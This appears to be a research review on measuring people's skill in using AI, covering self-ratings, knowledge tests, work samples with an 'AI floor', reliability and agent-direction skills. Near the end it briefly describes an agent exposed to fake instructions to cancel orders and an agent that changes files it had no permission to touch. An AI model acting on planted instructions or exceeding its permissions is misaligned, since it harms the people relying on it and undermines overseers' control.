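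Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard ones. If the two tests rank the agents differently, the developer should trust the results with people. For a medical chatbot, the smaller test would also have to record what people decide to do after the conversation, because someone who needs an ambulance may stay at home even when the transcript contains the right diagnosis.

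## Tests of skill in using AI: questionnaires and work samples

An employer hiring a contract manager could assess how well candidates work with AI by asking them to rate themselves, testing what they know about AI, or watching them do a piece of work with it. Self-rating is the most common method. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) cites a 2024 review that found 16 measures of "AI literacy" (the knowledge and skills people need to understand and use AI), 13 of which relied on self-rating.

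### Self-ratings and test scores

*How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared self-ratings with test scores for 288 schoolteachers and trainee teachers in Taiwan. They rated statements such as "I am skilled in using AI applications to help me complete daily tasks" from 1 to 5. They also took a multiple-choice test with questions set in the classroom. In one question, they had to pick the task best suited to a chatbot with a high "temperature", a setting that makes its answers more varied.

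Each teacher received four self-rated scores and three test scores. The 12 correlations between them ranged from 0.07 to 0.24. Random error can explain only a little of the gap. To estimate what a correlation would be without such error, we can divide it by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Even with the lowest reliabilities in the study, 0.75 and 0.63, the highest correlation rises only to

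0.24 / √(0.75 × 0.63) ≈ 0.35

Some teachers overrated themselves and others underrated themselves. One group of 43 rated themselves highly but did worse on the test, while another group of 59 gave themselves low ratings and scored close to the average. Of the 186 teachers who had some AI training, 75 belonged to a group that slightly overrated itself, and no such group appeared among the 102 without training. Training may raise people's confidence more than their knowledge, but the teachers who took it may have been more confident from the start.

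Verí pooled three earlier correlations between self-ratings and test scores, from 2,765 German-speaking adults in total, and got 0.055 (95% interval −0.047 to 0.156). If scores are normally distributed, an employer who picks whichever of two candidates rates herself higher has about a 52% chance of picking the one who would do better on the test. In one of the same studies, two knowledge tests correlated with each other at 0.58, so picking the candidate who scored higher on one test would give a 70% chance of picking the one who would do better on the other.

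The pooled figure is unreliable. All three correlations come from one research programme and one family of questionnaires. The largest study has 77% of the weight, and its reported correlation and p-value are inconsistent with its sample size. Without that study, the estimate is 0.107, with an interval from −0.75 to 0.83, which is too wide to be useful. Verí calls the analysis exploratory and concludes only that it gives no basis for treating self-ratings and test scores as interchangeable.

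In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) compared the scores of 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15 on two questionnaires with how they used a chatbot. The pupils worked on six science problems, each with a suggested prompt that they could use or replace with their own. Half of the suggested prompts left out information that the chatbot needed. Questionnaire scores correlated with the quality of pupils' final answers at only 0.01 and 0.04, and neither questionnaire clearly predicted their behaviour. Pupils who were better at telling complete prompts from incomplete ones gave better answers.

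However, these results are weaker evidence against self-ratings of skill than they seem, because pupils didn't rate their skill with AI in either questionnaire. One covered attitudes, such as whether pupils trusted a chatbot and found it useful, and the other covered general awareness of their own thinking.

The results are better evidence against using questionnaires to evaluate training. Two days before the task, 76 of the pupils had attended a two-hour workshop on how chatbots work and fail. After accepting an incomplete prompt, these pupils asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. They also scored slightly higher on the task (11.4 against 10.3 out of 20). Yet the workshop hardly changed their answers to the questionnaire about AI. The school had assigned whole classes to the workshop by timetable, so the groups may have differed beforehand. Follow-up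 questions after incomplete prompts were associated with better task answers only among pupils who had attended the workshop, which is another reason to be cautious about counting such questions as a sign of fluency.

Some self-reports are more useful. Verí describes a 13-item questionnaire about critical thinking that covers habits such as verifying what an AI says. People who scored higher on it judged claims more accurately in a fact-checking task. People may find it easier to report how often they check a source than to judge their own skill.

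### Knowledge tests

*GLAT* (2024) presents a 20-question multiple-choice test of knowledge about generative AI. In the study, 83 students in health-related subjects took the test, then used a chatbot to help them interpret charts of nurses' teamwork. Students who scored one standard deviation higher on the test did 0.22 standard deviations better on the task, after adjusting for their skill at reading charts and their results without the chatbot. Self-rated skill with ChatGPT had no clear link to performance (the estimate was −0.16).

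This is some evidence that knowledge tests are better than self-ratings, but it comes from one small study. A general test of chart reading predicted the results somewhat better (0.32). For a job that involves contracts, testing how well candidates read contracts might also be more informative than testing what they know about AI.

Candidates can also know what to do and still not do it. In one GLAT question, they choose what to do next with an AI summary of a research paper. The options include accepting the summary, asking the AI for more detail and checking the original paper. In an early trial, 72% of students answered correctly, but fewer might open the paper when they are in a hurry and the summary looks fine.

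Other questions require technical vocabulary, such as "token" and "retrieval-augmented generation" (having a model look up documents before it answers). Zhang and colleagues object that these questions may measure whether teachers know the terms instead of whether they can use AI in their work. Knowledge questions also go out of date. One GLAT question is about whether a language model is likely to summarise the latest financial trends accurately. In 2024, a good reason to say no was that a model's training data ends at a certain date, but many chatbots can now search the web.

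### When the AI can do the task alone

In a work-sample test, candidates do part of the job, which avoids the gap between knowing how to do something and doing it. For example, an employer could give each candidate a contract, a chatbot and an hour to write a summary. But a candidate could paste the contract into the chatbot and hand in its output unchanged, so the employer first needs to know how well the chatbot does the task alone.

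| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 92 | 55 |
| Candidates using the AI | 90 to 95 | 50 to 85 |

She would learn little about the candidates from Test A, because someone who copied the AI's answer would score about as well as everyone else. On Test B, a candidate who scores 85 may have added 30 points to what the AI would score alone, and one who scores 50 may have made its work worse.

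Banning AI would avoid this problem, but the test would measure a different skill. Riedl and Weidmann estimated a correlation of only 0.34 (95% interval 0.15 to 0.54) between people's ability to solve problems alone and their ability to solve them with AI. The correlation was 0.64 among people who had answered more questions alone, which makes the estimate more precise. Even with a correlation of 0.64, the candidate who does best without AI often wouldn't do best with it.

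Peh and colleagues have developed a statistical model for tests in which candidates may use AI. They define a cheap strategy as a way of answering that takes little effort and none of the skill the test should measure, such as pasting in the task and sending back the reply. The "AI floor", c, is the success rate of the best cheap strategy. If F is the chance that a candidate can do the human part of a task, her chance of passing it is

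P = c + (1 − c) × F

Candidates who can do the human part pass. The others use the low-effort strategy, and a share c of them (the floor) pass anyway. With a floor of 0.92, someone with a 20% chance of being able to do the human part passes 94% of the time, and someone with an 80% chance passes 98% of the time. With a floor of 0.55, they pass 64% and 91% of the time, so the two are much easier to tell apart.

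Adding tasks can offset a high floor, but a very high floor would require more contracts than most candidates would sit through. A test with floor c needs (1 + c) / (1 − c) times as many tasks as a test without a floor to measure people at the middle of the scale (F = 0.5) equally precisely. A floor of 0.1 requires 1.2 times as many tasks, a floor of 0.55 requires 3.4 times as many, and a floor of 0.92 requires 24 times as many.

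Under the model, nobody does worse than they would by copying the AI's output. The candidate who scored 50 on Test B may have done worse, as people do when they overrule correct advice. Peh and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is a simplification, because real candidates mix strategies and edit some of the AI's output.

### Trying each task on the AI first

Evaluators can estimate the floor before anyone takes the test, by running the AI on each task many times. If it fails all n attempts, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is

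1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Five failures out of five show only that the floor is below 45%. It takes 29 failures in a row to show that it is below 10%.

The evaluator also has to try the best low-effort strategy, which may be to paste the task in pieces or forward each new message as it arrives. Peh and colleagues drafted 16 questions for a test of their own, and for ten of them, sending the AI's reply unchanged wasn't enough to pass. When they considered stronger low-effort strategies, they found that these would fail in every condition on only three of the ten. On another three, the strategies would fail only if the candidate pasted the material once.

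In about 700 runs in October 2026, a current commercial model handled many features that normally make a task harder. It detected a conflict between two figures in 10 of 10 runs. When researchers gave it the source material and a draft containing errors, it corrected every error in every run. In a test with seeded errors, candidates who may use AI and have both the contract and the faulty summary can therefore paste in both and have the AI find the mistakes.

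Rewording a task can also change the floor. In one task, the model usually made a mistake that a careful person would have removed. When the researchers added six background facts that made no difference to the human part of the task, the mistake appeared in 4 of 10 runs, down from 9. An evaluator who writes a second version of a task therefore has to test that version on the AI too, even if people would find both equally hard.

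Peh and colleagues describe three ways to keep the floor low.

- The task can require something the AI doesn't have or do at the start, such as reacting to a message that arrives later or stopping an agent.
- It can rely on a mistake that the model tends to make, although a new model may not make it.
- The evaluator can switch the AI off and ask candidates about the work they have just handed in.

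The second is the least stable. The first also has a weakness, because a candidate can paste the later message into the chat too.

### Scoring the human contribution

Peh and colleagues mark the finished work regardless of who drafted it, because the person who sends it is responsible for it. They then switch off the AI and ask the candidate short questions about what she sent. Suppose her summary says that customers have 60 days to pay, but the contract says 45. If she correctly remembers that the summary says 60, she gets credit for knowing her own work but separately loses marks for the error. These questions cover only the work she has just done, so they don't measure how well she would later perform without AI.

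Such questions can reveal that someone who produced a good result doesn't understand it. Peh and colleagues cite research in which about a third of programming students struggled to explain their own code, including many whose code had passed every test. But the questions may favour people who read and write fluently, and Peh and colleagues say this needs a fairness study.

In checking tasks, candidates must correct the errors and leave true statements alone. A serious failure, such as leaking private data, limits the result however good the rest of the work is. Speed doesn't count towards the score, because candidates who copy the AI's output without reading it would finish fastest.

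Candidates who don't use AI fail, since they provide no evidence of how well they can use it. This makes sense for a certificate in using AI, but an employer who only wants good contract summaries might reject an excellent candidate this way.

The researchers tried these rules on 155 runs in which a simulated candidate simply sent the AI's output. One run reached the passing standard, 85 reached the basic level, and 69 fell below it. In a separate trial, simulated candidates who worked carefully passed five of six tasks. So the rules can distinguish copying from careful work, at least in simulation.

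It is much less clear whether the tasks would work with people, because Peh and colleagues have no results from human candidates yet. They had also revised the tasks until copying no longer worked with this model, which makes the results look better than they would with new tasks or another model. They screen each new task with only five runs. They have a commercial interest in the test, which their employer, the Straits Institute for Applied AI, is developing as a product. They propose comparing scores with supervisors' judgements of real work to find out whether the test predicts performance at work.

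### Repeatable scores and new models

A wide range of scores, as on Test B, can arise by chance even when candidates are equally skilled. Suppose the test has 20 pass-or-fail tasks and every candidate has the same 70% chance of passing each one. About 95% of candidates would score between 50% and 85%. Before using the scores to choose between candidates, the employer has to check that people who do well on one set of tasks also do well on another.

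More tasks help. If the reliability of a single task is 0.2, the reliability of a test with k similar tasks is

(k × 0.2) / (1 + (k − 1) × 0.2)

This gives 0.71 for ten tasks and 0.83 for twenty. Work samples usually need many tasks, because people who do well on one often do much worse on the next. AI adds more chance, because two candidates who type the same request can get different answers. In a trial of Peh and colleagues' test with one task for each area of skill, one careless mistake was enough to fail the whole test. Riedl and Weidmann make no claims about individuals, because three questions answered alone were too few to rank any one person precisely.

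A new model can also make a good test useless. Anthropic has used a take-home test to hire engineers. Candidates had to make a program run faster on a simulated chip, and they could use AI. Hume reports in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* that more than 1,000 candidates completed it. By May 2025, over half of them would have done better by leaving the task entirely to Claude, and Claude Opus 4 then beat almost everyone within the four-hour limit. Hume built a second version that began where Opus 4 started to struggle, and cut the limit to two hours. Several months later, Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human score within those two hours, which was achieved by someone who had also used Claude heavily.

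Hume considered requiring candidates to do much better than Claude alone. But people typically spent half of the two hours understanding the problem, and Claude worked so fast that their best strategy might have been to watch. The replacement test uses puzzles in a tiny, unusual programming language. Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle Hume tried on it, and early scores fit well with the quality of candidates' past work. However, the puzzles are less like the job than the original test was, and stronger models have appeared since.

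Peh and colleagues treat a change of model as a new version of the test. They would re-estimate every floor, drop the tasks that the new model can do alone, and use some tasks shared by both versions to link the old and new scores. An employer could avoid this work by keeping the old model, but the test would then measure how well people use a tool they may no longer have at work.

### When it is right to let the AI do everything

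A skilled user might object that it can be right to leave everything to the AI. If the AI scores 92 alone and most people's changes make its work worse, sending its answer unchanged shows good judgement. A test that rewarded visible editing would penalise users who do this and encourage pointless changes.

A careless candidate would send the same answer as a careful one, so no marking scheme can distinguish them from that piece of work alone. The employer could instead give each candidate ten AI summaries, eight of them correct and two with mistakes that the AI doesn't catch when asked to check its work.

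| Candidate | Mistakes corrected | Correct summaries spoiled | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends everything unread | 0 of 2 | 0 of 8 | 8 |
| Rewrites everything | 2 of 2 | 3 of 8 | 7 |
| Checks, and changes only what is wrong | 2 of 2 | 0 of 8 | 10 |

If this kind of test leaves out every task that the AI can do alone, candidates can't show that they know when to accept its work unchanged, which is part of the skill. Peh and colleagues partly deal with this by mixing true statements with errors in their checking tasks. In Riedl and Weidmann's data, skill in working with AI helped slightly more on questions that the AI tended to get right alone. We would expect the opposite if the skill consisted mainly of correcting the AI's mistakes. However, the effect was small and the models were old.

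A test could also reward candidates for deciding how much checking a task deserves. Suppose that 1% of AI summaries contain a serious mistake, and that half an hour of checking costs $30 and catches 80% of such mistakes. If a mistake in a contract summary costs $20,000, checking saves an average of $160 per summary (0.01 × 0.8 × $20,000), which is well above the $30 it costs. If a mistake in the notes from an internal meeting costs $500, checking saves an average of only $4, so it is better to send the notes unread. An evaluator who expected careful checking in both cases would penalise candidates for making the right decision about the notes.

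### Directing agents

Skill in directing AI agents is harder to test, because people have to make decisions while the agent works. Verí reviewed 24 publications and found no validated test of individuals that covers all of the following skills:

- giving an agent only the permissions it needs
- noticing when new evidence means that the plan has to change
- choosing whether to continue, go back to a version that worked, start again or ask for help
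- keeping the review of the work separate from the agent that produced it
- preventing agents that work in parallel from interfering with each other
- checking independently that the work is finished, and reporting any checks that failed or never ran

Some existing measures cover parts of this list. One, from US Navy robotics training, uses realistic scenarios. Another scores how teams of people and agents behave in a game. Verí did not search the literature exhaustively, so other tests may exist.

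Judging people by what their agents do can be misleading. Peh and colleagues had an agent handle a stream of simulated messages overnight, including demands for refunds and fake instructions to cancel orders. The agent acted safely whether its own instructions were careful or only one line long. An employer who graded candidates by the damage their agents caused would have given careful and careless candidates the same mark.

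Conversely, an agent can deliver a correct result after changing files it had no permission to touch. Verí therefore suggests recording candidates' decisions during the task, such as which permissions they grant and what they do when a fact changes halfway through. Researchers could check whether the scores predict later performance by sampling the same people's work 30 and 60 days later and counting unsupported claims, unauthorised actions and work that someone had to redo.
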